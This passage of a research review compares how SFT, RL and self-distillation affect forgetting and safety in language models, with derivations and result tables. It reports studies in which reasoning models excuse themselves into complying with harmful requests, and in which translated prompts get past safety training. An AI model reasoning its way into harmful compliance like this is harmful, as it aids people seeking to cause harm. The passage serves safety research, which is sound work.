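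There is a mathematical reason why freshness might matter. SFT changes the parameters in the direction that raises log π(y) for each training answer y, where π is the model's policy. If the answers are unfiltered samples from π itself, these changes average out to zero:

Σ π(y) ∇ log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = 0,

because the probabilities always add up to 1. Filtering out wrong answers leaves a push toward correctness, which fades as the model makes fewer mistakes. If the answers come from an earlier version of the model, the sum no longer cancels, and training keeps pushing toward the particular wordings in the dataset even if the model already answers correctly.

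Age may not be the whole explanation. Self-SFT kept every correct answer out of five, so it may have had more training examples than SFT, and therefore more updates.

Training on old answers can also be fairly harmless. Chen and colleagues saved the answers a model wrote during a GRPO run and used them for SFT. The resulting model learned slightly less than one trained with GRPO and forgot only slightly more.

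### SFT and RL as two directions of KL divergence

Chen and colleagues explain the difference between SFT and RL with KL divergence. Let π₀ be the starting model, π the model in training and π* the target policy. For a given prompt, the SFT loss is

−Σ π*(y) log π(y) = KL(π*‖π) + H(π*).

H(π*) is the entropy of the target, which training cannot change, so SFT minimizes KL(π*‖π), the forward KL.

RL with a penalty for moving away from the starting model maximizes

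E[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π₀),

where r is the reward, β sets the strength of the penalty, and the average is over answers sampled from π. The best possible policy for this objective is

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β[log π*(y) − log π₀(y) + log Z]. If we put this into the objective, the terms with π₀ cancel, which leaves

−β KL(π‖π*) + β log Z.

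Z does not depend on π, so RL minimizes KL(π‖π*), the reverse KL.

SFT and RL can also have different targets. When SFT uses the 70B model's answers, π* is that model's policy, whereas RL's π* is the starting model with its correct answers made more likely. With β = 0.05, the value Chen and colleagues used, the formula multiplies the weight of a correct answer relative to a wrong one by e²⁰, or about 485 million. RL's target is then practically the starting model with its wrong answers removed, which is also the distribution Self-SFT draws its training data from. So Self-SFT and RL have nearly the same target but minimize the divergence in opposite directions.

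### A simulation with two humps

Forward KL is large if the model gives little probability to something that is common under the target, so minimizing it spreads the model's probability over everything the target covers. Reverse KL is large if the model often produces something that is rare under the target, so a model can keep it low by covering only one part of the target well. By this reasoning, RL should forget more than SFT.

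Chen and colleagues show in a simulation why the opposite can happen. The target distribution has two humps on a line. The old hump represents existing knowledge, is centered at −3 and holds 75% of the probability. The new hump represents the new task and is centered at 3.5. They measure learning and forgetting by how much the policy overlaps with each hump, and stop training once the overlap with the new one has risen by 0.9.

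The policy was at first a single bell curve over the old hump, so it could reach the new hump only by moving or widening. Its overlap with the old hump fell by 0.64 with forward KL (SFT) and by 0.70 with reverse KL (RL). SFT caused less forgetting than RL, as expected from the usual reasoning.

The ranking reverses if the policy also has two humps, with its second starting at 0.5. Forward KL uses samples from the new part of the target, so it stretches the second hump toward them and then takes probability from the old hump, where no samples fall. The old overlap dropped by 0.12. A lower learning rate reduced this drop, but then the policy failed to learn the new hump. Reverse KL, which uses samples from the policy itself, moved the second hump across and left the old one largely intact.

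This advantage of RL depends on how far the second hump has to move. The distance was 3 in these runs. When Chen and colleagues increased it to between 4 and 6, training with reverse KL also began to cause forgetting. A language model might likewise forget under RL if the new task is very different from anything it already does.

The simulation has no prompts, so it is a loose analogy for safety. In a language model, the damage from training on exam questions has to spread to how the model responds to harmful requests, and a simulation of two bell curves can't show how that happens.

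### Which part of RL protects old abilities?

Besides getting its answers from a different source than SFT, GRPO penalizes distance from the starting model (the KL penalty) and weights each answer by its advantage, which measures how its reward compares with the group average. Chen and colleagues removed the KL penalty and found about the same trade-off between learning and forgetting, except for Llama models trained on IFEval.

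To test the effect of the advantage estimate, they trained models with REINFORCE. As the earlier table shows, these models forgot little after learning MMLU and Countdown, though Llama 8B lost 7.7 points after learning IFEval, compared with 3.4 with GRPO. They conclude that fresh data protect old abilities and that the advantage estimate mainly helps with the new task. The Countdown result only weakly supports this, because Llama 8B gained only 7.5 points on that task, and a model that learns little would be expected to forget little anyway.

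*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) reports a more complete test on science questions, which varied whether the model had freshly generated the answers and whether training also used wrong answers. A method that trained only on the model's fresh correct answers behaved much like GRPO, an RL method. SimPO, which learns from stored pairs of right and wrong answers, behaved much like SFT. Training on wrong answers therefore does not explain why RL forgets less.

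### Distance from the starting model

Shenfeld and colleagues also argue that fresh data help because they keep the model close to where it started. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B on math, science questions and tool use with dozens of settings, and measured forgetting on six older benchmarks, none of which tests safety. The best predictor of forgetting was KL(π₀‖π), the divergence between the starting model and the trained one on the new task's prompts. A curve fitted to it explained 71% of the variation.

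In a smaller experiment with image classifiers, the change in the model's predictions on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. The task was to tell whether a handwritten digit was even or odd, and any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image. SFT has to use particular labels, such as 0 for every even digit, while RL accepts any correct one. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the correct labels closest to the starting model's own predictions, and SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than RL. Off-policy data can therefore preserve old abilities better than the model's own fresh answers if learning from the off-policy data changes the model less.

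Suppose a model gives two correct answers probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and wrong answers 0.6 in total. Removing the wrong answers and rescaling gives the correct ones 0.75 and 0.25. The KL divergence of this new policy from the old one is log(1/0.4), or 0.92, the smallest possible for a policy that is always correct. If a teacher always gives the less likely of the two correct answers, copying it produces a divergence of log(1/0.1), or 2.30. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that RL with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the closest fully correct policy, under conditions that neural networks do not generally meet.

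Training on correct answers may change a model more than necessary partly because of the answers' style. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows theoretically, for a simple one-token classifier, that SFT on correct demonstrations can disrupt earlier predictions because the model also learns the demonstrations' style. Exact RL avoids this if the model starts with no preference between styles, because it rewards correct answers equally whatever their style.

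Self-SFT is harder to explain this way. Like the filtering step in the example, it keeps only the starting model's correct answers, so its target is the fully correct policy closest to the starting model. Yet Llama 1B lost 34.6 points on other tasks after learning MMLU with Self-SFT. Its KL divergence from the starting model was 39.3, compared with 4.1 after GRPO, so the training evidently moved the model much further than the task required.

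Chen and colleagues also question the link between KL and forgetting. Across all 18 runs in their table, the correlation was 0.52, so KL accounted for 27% of the variation in forgetting. Pooling the tasks makes this a harsh test, because the divergences are far larger on Countdown than on the others. But even within single tasks, the model with the smaller divergence forgot more in four of the six comparisons between Self-SFT and SFT. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) also starts from the premise that KL does not fully predict forgetting. In that study, RL preserved more of the internal circuits of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model than SFT did, but it learned the new task more slowly.

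### The same borrowed answers with smaller updates

Joshi and colleagues dispute that training on another model's answers causes severe forgetting. They reran Chen and colleagues' MMLU and IFEval experiments on the Llama models, changing the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, and the batch size, the number of examples used for each update. Chen and colleagues' paper gives a learning rate of 0.000005 for SFT on the 8B model, but their released script uses 0.00005, which Joshi and colleagues took as the baseline.

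With the baseline settings, Llama 8B gained 9.3 points on MMLU and lost an average of 33.0 on other tasks. With a fifth of the learning rate and a batch size of 16 instead of 128, it gained 12.1 points on MMLU and 0.6 on other tasks. Both runs used answers from the 70B model, so most of the original drop was due to the training settings. With GRPO, Llama 8B gained 12.0 points on MMLU and lost 1.2 on other tasks.

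The 1B model did not recover completely. Its drop after learning MMLU shrank from 24.0 to 2.7 points, compared with 0.1 for GRPO, and it gained less on MMLU than with GRPO. After learning IFEval, it dropped 3.9 points, compared with 0.3 for GRPO. A small student may be less able to reproduce the 70B model's answers without disturbing its other abilities.

Chen and colleagues had tried a lower learning rate with Self-SFT. It reduced forgetting, but the model did not reach the same accuracy on the new task, even after ten epochs. Joshi and colleagues did not rerun Self-SFT, so we don't know whether smaller batches would also make stale answers harmless. Poor tuning is less likely to explain the results in *RL's Razor*, since Shenfeld and colleagues compared the best trade-offs from many settings, including learning rates and batch sizes as low as these.

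Joshi and colleagues also report separate safety scores for Qwen 7B. They compared SFT with on-policy self-distillation, a method that Shenfeld and others proposed in 2026. The student generates an answer, and a slowly updated copy of the student, which is also given a reference answer, acts as the teacher for each token. The loss is a forward KL at each token, so training on fresh data does not require reverse KL. Before training, Qwen 7B scored 21.5% on WildJailbreak and 77.2% on WildGuardTest. The table shows how many points it lost.

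| New task | WildJailbreak: SFT / on-policy | WildGuardTest: SFT / on-policy |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 3.6 / 8.1 | 2.1 / 4.3 |
| Tool use | 3.9 / 5.8 | 3.5 / 2.9 |
| Bar exam questions | 10.9 / 9.8 | 12.0 / 6.3 |

Safety declined in all twelve results. On science questions, where both methods used the same learning rate and batch size, training on the model's own fresh answers reduced safety about twice as much as training on another model's answers. On bar exam questions, it reduced safety less. These figures also depend on how Joshi and colleagues chose the settings. They added the gain on the new task to the average change across nine older abilities, so a point lost on one safety set counted a ninth as much as a point gained on the new task.

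## Reasoning models trained on another model's worked solutions

A reasoning model writes out its working, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Many developers of open models make reasoning models by fine-tuning a smaller chat model on a stronger model's solutions to math and coding problems. These solutions contain no harmful content. Other developers use RL with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether the model's final answer is correct.

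### An audit before and after training

*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared SFT and RL using eight models derived from Qwen 2.5. Two, s1.1-32B and OpenThinker-32B, were trained with SFT on published sets of worked solutions. The other six were trained with RL.

The researchers tested each trained model and its starting model on 1,418 harmful prompts from five sets. BeaverTails, a broad collection of harmful requests, supplied 1,000, and the rest covered hate speech, divisive topics, physical danger and other harmful questions. One scoring model rated each answer's harmfulness from 0 to 4, and a second classified the answer as harmful or not. The table gives the average change from before to after training, with 95% confidence intervals.

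| Training | Change in harm score | p | Change in share of harmful answers | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL | −0.019 (−0.040 to 0.006) | 0.971 | −3.2 points (−4.1 to −2.3) | 1.000 |
| SFT | +0.828 (0.784 to 0.871) | <0.001 | +24.8 points (22.7 to 26.7) | <0.001 |

The p-values come from tests for an increase in harm only. Values near 1 mean that the RL results lean toward a decrease, but they don't show that every RL model stayed safe. The next table gives each model's share of harmful answers across the five sets combined, with each set weighted by its number of prompts.

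| Starting model | Training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RL (REINFORCE++) | 59.8% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RL (SimpleRL-Zoo) | 59.8% | 51.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RL (SimpleRL-Zoo) | 26.0% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RL on code (CodeR1) | 14.5% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RL on math | 14.5% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RL on math | 9.8% | 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (OpenThinker) | 9.8% | 25.0% |
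| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (s1.1) | 9.8% | 44.1% |

The RL average fell only because of the two models that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which already gave harmful answers to most of the prompts. The other four RL models all became more harmful, by 2.4 points on average. On BeaverTails alone, the 32B model's harmfulness rose from 9.9% to 15.7%, too large a rise to attribute to chance. RL therefore also weakened safety somewhat, but much less than SFT did from the same 32B starting model.

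### Why rewarding correct answers might leave safety alone

Cho and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. They treat a model as first choosing a solution path r and then writing an answer along it. Each path has a fixed probability of success, g(r), and a fixed probability of being safe, s(r). RL with a KL penalty then has the optimum given in the previous section, with paths in place of answers:

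p*(r) = p₀(r) w(r) / Z, with w(r) = exp(g(r)/β).

Average safety under the new policy is E₀[s·w] / E₀[w], where E₀ is an average over the starting model's paths. Subtracting the original safety, E₀[s], gives

change in safety = Cov₀(s, w) / E₀[w].

Safety changes only if it covaries with the weight w, which rises with success. Suppose a model has three paths and β is 0.5.

| Path | Starting probability | Success | Safety | w | New probability |
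|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.43 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 | 7.39 | 0.47 |

Training raises the success rate from 45% to 69%, but safety falls from 84% to 75% because the most successful path is the least safe. The same training would raise safety from 81% to 86% if B and C swapped safety values, and would leave it unchanged if all three paths were equally safe.

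Cho and colleagues assume that success and safety are statistically independent, in which case the covariance is zero. If this assumption fails, their upper bound on the change in safety is √χ², where χ² = Σ p*(r)²/p₀(r) − 1. In the example, the bound is 0.72 and the actual change is 0.09. With a very small β, the new policy almost always takes path C, safety falls to 50%, and the bound is 2, which is uninformative because a probability can't change by more than 1. Cho and colleagues used β values of 0.0001 and 0.001 in their own training. They also stopped training early, which may have protected safety more than the KL penalty did.

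The independence assumption is easy to satisfy because the formula applies to each prompt separately, but this also weakens the theorem. On a math problem, nearly every path is safe, so there is little safety to lose. A harmful request has no correct answer to reward, so w is the same for every path and the formula predicts no change. But a real model uses the same parameters for both kinds of prompt, and learning to persist with a hard math problem might also make it persist with a harmful request. The theorem does not account for this spillover.

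Nor does the theorem depend on who wrote the training data, since any method that reached the same optimum would be equally safe.

### Other differences between the two groups

The SFT models in the audit were trained with a different loss from the RL models, on different problems and probably longer solutions. They also improved far more at math. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a math competition, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 13.3%. The RL version scored 16.7%, one more correct answer, while the SFT models s1.1 and OpenThinker scored 53.3% and 60.0%. The RL model may have kept its refusals partly because training changed it so little.

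Unlike Chen and colleagues in their controlled comparison, Cho and colleagues did not include a model fine-tuned on its own solutions, so their audit can't separate the effect of training on another model's solutions from the effect of SFT itself. The two SFT models also differed by 19 points despite starting from the same model, so the choice of dataset or training settings evidently matters a great deal.

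Results for other RL models are less reassuring. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) gave 313 harmful requests to a range of open reasoning models and the models they came from. Attack success rates were below 5% for the original models and 60–95% for the reasoning versions. Two of the model families, UniReason and Nemotron, received only RL as their reasoning training. However, Nemotron's developers applied RL to a model already distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so some of its loss of safety may have come before the RL.

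Yong and Bach found that the models often reasoned their way into complying. Asked how to steal customers' credit card details from a shop, s1.1-7B reasoned that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defenses. Such reasoning appeared in 20–60% of the successful attacks. In more than 85% of these cases, the model also correctly noted that the request was harmful or illegal, so it could still recognize harm.

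s1.1 probably didn't copy these excuses from its training data either. Yong and Bach searched that data for phrases common in the excuses, such as "maybe the user" and "hypothetical", and found none. They also paused s1.1-7B at each excuse and had it write a different sentence instead. The excuses shifted its internal activations toward compliance and away from recognizing harm, while the replacement sentences had almost no effect.

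Thinking before answering can also make a model less safe. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested Qwen3 models with thinking mode on and off, which changes no parameters. Turning it on increased the share of unsafe final answers at all four model sizes, by 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points, though the increase for the largest model could be chance. Comparing a chat model with a reasoning model therefore mixes the effect of the training data with the effect of thinking before answering.

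The same researchers tested versions of OLMo 3, an open model, that went straight from pretraining to RL. On SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, the pretrained model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time. The rate was 35.1% after RL on math and 25.7% after RL on code, but 55.7% after RL on general tasks. On a second benchmark, RL on math raised the rate from 35.4% to 39.2%. All the RL-trained versions learned from their own outputs, so fresh data alone did not determine how safe they became.

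How training methods rank also depends on which safety constraint is tested. Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, tested open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The distilled models' safety score on a set of adversarial prompts fell from 80% to 20%, but they did better than models trained with reinforcement learning on other measures.

| Measure | Chat models | SFT | RL | Distilled |
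|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, neutral instructions | 17.7% | 41.9% | 31.4% | 20.3% |
| Stereotyped answers, neutral instructions | 4.9% | 4.5% | 14.4% | 10.5% |
| Refusal of harmless ethics questions | 0.5% | 82.7% | 15.8% | 32.0% |

The SFT and distilled groups overlap in method, since Yong and Bach describe both s1.1 and the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 as products of SFT. The RL group doesn't isolate the effect of RL either, because one of its models, DeepScaleR, began as a distilled model but Kini and colleagues compared it with an ordinary Qwen chat model. The table is better evidence that reasoning training can weaken several constraints than that any one method is safest.

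### Comparing models that have learned equally well

A fairer test would train each model to the same level of skill and then measure its safety. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argue for choosing training settings to meet a capability goal. They fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen chat models on tasks with checkable answers, kept the most accurate version of each, and tested it on 1,840 harmful prompts.

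SFT sometimes lowered the rate of harmful responses. Training on 10,000 science questions with worked answers raised Llama 8B's accuracy from 48.1% to 74.1% and reduced its harm rate from 5.1% to 3.6%. The harm rate also fell for both Qwen models but rose slightly for Llama 1B. The worked answers averaged only 339 tokens, so the result may not apply to long chains of thought. Harm generally rose in the first one or two passes through the data and then declined, so stopping early could make the same training look less safe.

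The study by Vishnubhotla and colleagues also shows that a safety method can look more effective than it is if capability is ignored. SafeLoRA adjusts the changes made by fine-tuning to preserve the difference between an aligned model and its unaligned version. After training on school math, the safest SafeLoRA version of Llama 8B had a harm rate of 2.5%, compared with 6.9% for ordinary fine-tuning, but its accuracy was only 49.7%, barely above the 45.9% it started with. The most accurate SafeLoRA version had a harm rate of 3.2% and an accuracy of 67.8%, close to the 68.5% from ordinary fine-tuning. Because the accuracies are similar, this second comparison shows that SafeLoRA did improve safety here.

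Even with capability scores, single-letter or missing answers can distort measured harm rates in either direction. After training on multiple-choice questions, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model often answered harmful requests with a single letter. The judge marked many of these answers unsafe, and the measured harm rate rose from 27.0% to 48.7%. Latif and colleagues found that VibeThinker-3B, a reasoning model, gave a final answer to only 63.8% of the prompts in one benchmark. Counting the missing answers as safe would have lowered its unsafe rate from 18.3% to 11.7%, even though an unfinished answer is not a refusal.

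### Repairing the damage

A small amount of safety data can restore much of the safety that reasoning training removes. Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B on its original 1,000 worked solutions plus 50 examples of reasoning about safety. The new model refused more than 95% of harmful requests and kept its reasoning ability. The 50 examples came from STAR-1, a dataset written by a larger teacher model, according to *ThinkSafe* (2026), so training on another model's outputs can restore safety constraints as well as weaken them.

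Latif and colleagues made VibeThinker-3B safer without training it on a teacher model's answers. At each step, they made 30 slightly altered copies of the model, had another model grade the copies' responses, and moved the parameters toward the better copies while also pulling them back toward their starting values. With only 30 training prompts, half of them harmless, the rate of unsafe responses fell from 15.4% to 9.9%, and math accuracy went from 93.0% to 92.5%. These results come from a single training run, and the same model graded responses in training and testing. The researchers say a separate test for over-refusal is still needed.

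### Developers' claims about copied models

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic said that illicitly distilled models "lack necessary safeguards" and are "unlikely to retain" the protections that US companies build, but it gave no safety measurements for the three companies' models. The same month, OpenAI told a US House committee that safeguards are often lost when developers copy capabilities through distillation, according to the Taipei Times (2026). By October, Anthropic was making the milder claim, in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), that illicit distillation copies capabilities "without creating proportionally robust safeguards".

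The audits support the milder claim that a student model can lose some of its safeguards when trained on solutions to math and coding problems, which contain no refusals for it to learn from. The risk is the same whether or not the teacher's developer permitted the training, so it also applies to a company that distills its own model. Whether the finished model lacks safeguards depends on what its developer does next. For s1.1-7B, adding 50 examples was enough to restore most refusals.

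## Safety lessons written by other models

The last two sections covered models trained on math, code and other ordinary tasks, where any loss of safety was a side effect. Developers also train models on examples of safe behavior. They can use pairs of better and worse answers or replay stored safety examples, but the simplest method is SFT on safe answers, often written by a stronger model. Even such training sometimes leaves a model less safe than before.

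### Refusals that raised the attack success rate

Safety training relies mostly on English, so translating a harmful request into another language can get around it. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, tried to fix this in three open models. They gave about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages to o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and fine-tuned the open models on its answers. They used LoRA, which freezes the model and trains a small set of added parameters, here about 0.5% of the total. They tested the fine-tuned models on 3,150 other harmful prompts, also in ten languages, with GPT-4o as the judge.

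In a second experiment, they trained the students only on o1-mini's simple refusals. The table gives attack success rates (ASR) and accuracy on GSM8K, the school math benchmark.

| Student | ASR: before / all answers / simple refusals | GSM8K, same order |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% / 13.9% / 5.9% | 70.4% / 62.6% / 61.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% / 21.6% / 12.0% | 60.6% / 53.0% / 55.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% / 8.3% / 4.0% | 92.1% / 87.5% / 87.7% |

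Training on all the answers raised every student's attack success rate. Repeated runs showed that Llama's increase could be due to chance, but the other two students' increases could not. The rate also rose in three larger models, by 8.4 points for Llama 2 13B, 6.8 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.9 for Qwen3 14B.

The teacher's ASR on the same test was only 3.1%, so a student that copied it perfectly would have become safer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that distillation amplified the teacher's rare mistakes, but they have better evidence that the type of answer mattered. They had another model sort o1-mini's answers, and it classed 57.2% as simple refusals and 33.1% as "boundary" answers, which are safe but engage with a sensitive topic, such as a controversial piece of history. A student might learn from these to engage with harmful requests without learning where o1-mini would stop.

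After training on the simple refusals alone, Llama's ASR was 6.67 points lower than at the start and Qwen's was 1.71 points lower. Gemma's was still 6.98 points higher. The teacher was the same in both experiments, so for two of the three students, whether training helped depended on the content of the answers. The cleaned dataset was smaller, with about 16,000 examples, but the amount of training probably doesn't explain the difference. When the researchers varied the number of passes through the full dataset from one to five, the ASR still rose or the models gave more unusable answers.

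Part of the erosion of Qwen's safety may reflect better language skills. Before training, 87% of its answers in Swahili were invalid, meaning irrelevant or nonsensical. After training, the model was better at answering in Swahili, including when it should have refused. The share of invalid answers fell by about 10 points, and the share of unsafe answers rose by a similar amount.

Math accuracy fell by 4 to 9 points with either dataset, so cleaning the data did not eliminate the drop. The study included no students trained on their own refusals, so it can't show whether they would have done better.

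### Safety reasoning from the model itself

*ThinkSafe* presents a method for making that comparison. It relies on the fact that a reasoning model can often recognize a harmful request even when it complies, as Yong and Bach also found. Before each harmful prompt, the researchers add an instruction telling the model that the prompt is harmful and that it should refuse. The model then writes its reasoning and answer. It answers harmless prompts without the instruction. A safety classifier discards unsafe answers, and the model trains on the rest with the instruction removed, so that it learns to refuse without being told. All the answers come from the model as it was before this training, so they become less like its current outputs as training proceeds, as in Self-SFT.

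The next table compares this with SFT on two borrowed datasets. SafeChain has 40,000 prompts with answers from a larger DeepSeek model, and STAR-1 has 1,000 examples, including the 50 used to repair s1.1-7B. The first number in each cell is the average of four failure rates, three for harmful answers and one for refusing harmless prompts, so lower is better. The second is average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks.

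| Student | Before | SafeChain | STAR-1 | Own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 48.2 / 45.0 | 45.3 / 39.9 | 41.9 / 41.7 | 29.7 / 44.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 35.3 / 64.9 | 37.6 / 60.9 | 25.6 / 65.0 | 17.4 / 64.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 22.6 / 74.5 | 31.6 / 73.9 | 20.4 / 74.6 | 5.1 / 77.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 19.6 / 76.1 | 29.4 / 78.7 | 15.4 / 78.6 | 4.5 / 78.4 |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | 50.2 / 53.8 | 45.8 / 53.5 | 47.7 / 52.2 | 42.2 / 57.3 |
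| R1-Distill 7B | 43.7 / 69.2 | 38.0 / 69.3 | 38.0 / 68.2 | 29.5 / 69.6 |
| R1-Distill 8B | 39.1 / 67.7 | 33.7 / 64.1 | 13.6 / 64.5 | 19.1 / 67.6 |

Training students on their own answers gave the lowest failure rate for six of the seven and lowered reasoning scores by at most one point. Training R1-Distill 8B on STAR-1 made it safer, but it then refused 12.0% of harmless prompts, compared with 1.6% after training on its own answers.

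SafeChain left three of the Qwen3 models less safe than before, so safety also eroded outside the multilingual study. On Qwen3 8B, most of the increase in harmful answers came from one benchmark, StrongReject, where the rate rose from 4.5% to 39.0%.

These datasets differ in more than their source, so the researchers also had Qwen3 1.7B and R1-Distill 1.5B each generate safety data with the refusal instruction, then trained each model on the other's data. Training on Qwen's data lowered R1-Distill's failure rate by 14.3 points, compared with 8.0 points when it trained on its own. Qwen was the safer model to begin with, which probably made its answers better safety examples.

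The drawback was weaker reasoning in both directions of the swap. Qwen lost 22.6 points and fell to about 42, well below the 53.8 scored by the model whose answers it was trained on, so that model's weaker reasoning does not fully explain the drop. A larger pair, Qwen3 8B and R1-Distill 7B, showed a similar pattern.

### Why a model's own refusals should change it less

*ThinkSafe* explains the lower cost with the same reasoning that Shenfeld and colleagues applied to correct answers. Let p be the starting model, α the probability that it answers a given prompt safely, and p⁺ its distribution over answers once the unsafe ones are removed. For any distribution r that contains only safe answers,

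KL(r‖p) = −log α + KL(r‖p⁺).

The first term is the least the model must change to become safe, and the second is zero only if r is p⁺. Suppose a model answers a prompt safely, by refusing, 20% of the time, and explains why in three quarters of those refusals. The first term is then −log 0.2, or 1.61. If a teacher refuses the same way but never explains why, copying it makes the second term log 4, or 1.39.

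The refusal instruction can change which kinds of refusal the model writes, so ThinkSafe's data do not follow p⁺ exactly for harmful prompts. The theorem guarantees a smaller divergence than with a teacher's data only if this distortion is small enough.

Before fine-tuning, Qwen3 1.7B's own safety answers were more probable under the model than STAR-1's. The geometric mean token probability was about 65% for its own answers and 14% for STAR-1's.

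Training a model on its own answers was not enough by itself to make it safer. In one experiment, the researchers left out the refusal instruction, sampled five answers to each prompt and kept the prompt only if all five were safe. After this training, Qwen3 8B's failure rate was 21.3%, up slightly from 19.6%. A prompt that the model answers safely half the time has only a 3% chance of passing this filter, so the data consisted mostly of prompts the model already handled well.

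The reasoning in the refusals also mattered for some models. When the researchers trained R1-Distill 7B on its own refusals with the reasoning removed, its failure rate was 44.4%, about the same as before training. Qwen3 0.6B, however, became slightly safer without the reasoning.

### Grading fresh answers with a safety instruction

On-policy self-distillation, which Joshi and colleagues used to teach new tasks, can also teach safety. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, call their version OPSA. It works as follows:

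1. Make a frozen copy of the starting model to act as the teacher.
2. Give the student a prompt x with no special instruction, and let it write a response y.
3. Give the teacher the same prompt with an added instruction c. If the prompt is harmful, c tells the teacher to refuse. If it is harmless, c tells the teacher to help.
4. At each position t in the response, compare the teacher's probabilities for the next token with the student's. Both continue from the student's own prefix, y₍<t₎.
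5. Update the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's, then sample new responses.

If π₀ is the frozen model and π the student, the loss is the average over prompts and over responses sampled from π of

Σₜ KL(π₀(· | c, x, y₍<t₎) ‖ π(· | x, y₍<t₎)).

This is a forward KL at each token. In their main experiments, Fu and colleagues used the average of the forward and reverse KL.

Suppose the student is about to answer a harmful request. It assigns a probability of 0.2 to a token that opens a refusal and 0.8 to "Sure", while the teacher assigns them 0.9 and 0.1. The forward KL at this position is 1.15. Later in the response, the student might assign two words probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 where the teacher assigns 0.6 and 0.4, for a KL of only 0.005. The first position adds over 200 times as much to the loss.

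The teacher has to continue from whatever the student wrote, so the student also gets practice at backing out of a response it has already started, which a careful teacher's own transcripts don't provide.

All this depends on the instruction, because fresh responses are of little use if the teacher grading them is no safer than the student. Fu and colleagues generated 30 candidate instructions and measured how often each one turned the frozen model's unsafe answer into a safe one. For Qwen3 0.6B, a weak instruction did so for 11% of harmful prompts and the best for 77.5%. After training on small datasets with 96 harmful prompts, the model gave harmful answers to 73.0% of requests in the standard HarmBench set with the weak instruction and 5.1% with the best one.

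### Fixed and fresh answers compared

Fu and colleagues trained five reasoning models on SafeChain's prompts in three ways: SFT on SafeChain's borrowed answers, SFT on each model's own fixed answers using ThinkSafe, and OPSA. The table gives percentages in the order before training / borrowed / own fixed / OPSA.

| Student | Harmful answers | Refusals of harmless prompts | Reasoning and coding accuracy |
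|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 65.9 / 46.7 / 19.0 / 15.4 | 1.7 / 2.5 / 14.8 / 6.4 | 51.7 / 39.1 / 44.3 / 48.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 49.2 / 40.5 / 13.8 / 3.9 | 0.2 / 1.3 / 4.6 / 11.9 | 71.4 / 66.3 / 67.8 / 72.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 27.3 / 34.0 / 1.1 / 1.9 | 0.8 / 0.8 / 8.1 / 6.2 | 84.0 / 84.3 / 83.3 / 86.6 |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | 73.3 / 51.1 / 42.0 / 32.3 | 0.7 / 2.6 / 13.9 / 6.3 | 61.2 / 59.8 / 57.6 / 60.9 |
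| R1-Distill 8B | 54.8 / 34.4 / 10.0 / 8.8 | 0.2 / 1.1 / 8.0 / 4.1 | 73.0 / 69.5 / 71.1 / 71.8 |

Fu and colleagues also found that training on SafeChain's answers made Qwen3 8B less safe. But it made the 1.7B version safer, whereas *ThinkSafe* had found the opposite. Fu and colleagues updated all the parameters rather than using LoRA, so the training method may affect whether the same answers improve or weaken safety.

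OPSA improved a combined score for harmful answers and over-refusal by 4.0 points on average, and accuracy by 3.0 points, compared with the model's own fixed answers. On harmful answers, the fixed answers did slightly better only with Qwen3 8B.

These two methods differ in more than freshness. OPSA matches probabilities, while SFT copies text. OPSA also instructs its teacher not to refuse harmless prompts, which the ThinkSafe method does not do, and this could explain much of the drop in over-refusal.

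*ThinkSafe* compares on-policy self-distillation with training on fixed answers on Qwen3 0.6B, using its simpler refusal instruction for both. On-policy self-distillation had a failure rate of 28.9%, compared with 29.7% for fixed answers, and reasoning accuracy of 45.7%, compared with 44.0%, but training took 37.2 hours instead of 2.6. A variant with fixed answers lowered the failure rate to 26.4%, with accuracy of 45.5%, by matching the starting model's full probabilities on harmless prompts. Fresh answers therefore seem to add little safety on their own, and OPSA's larger gains may come partly from its better instructions.

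### Where the corrections fall

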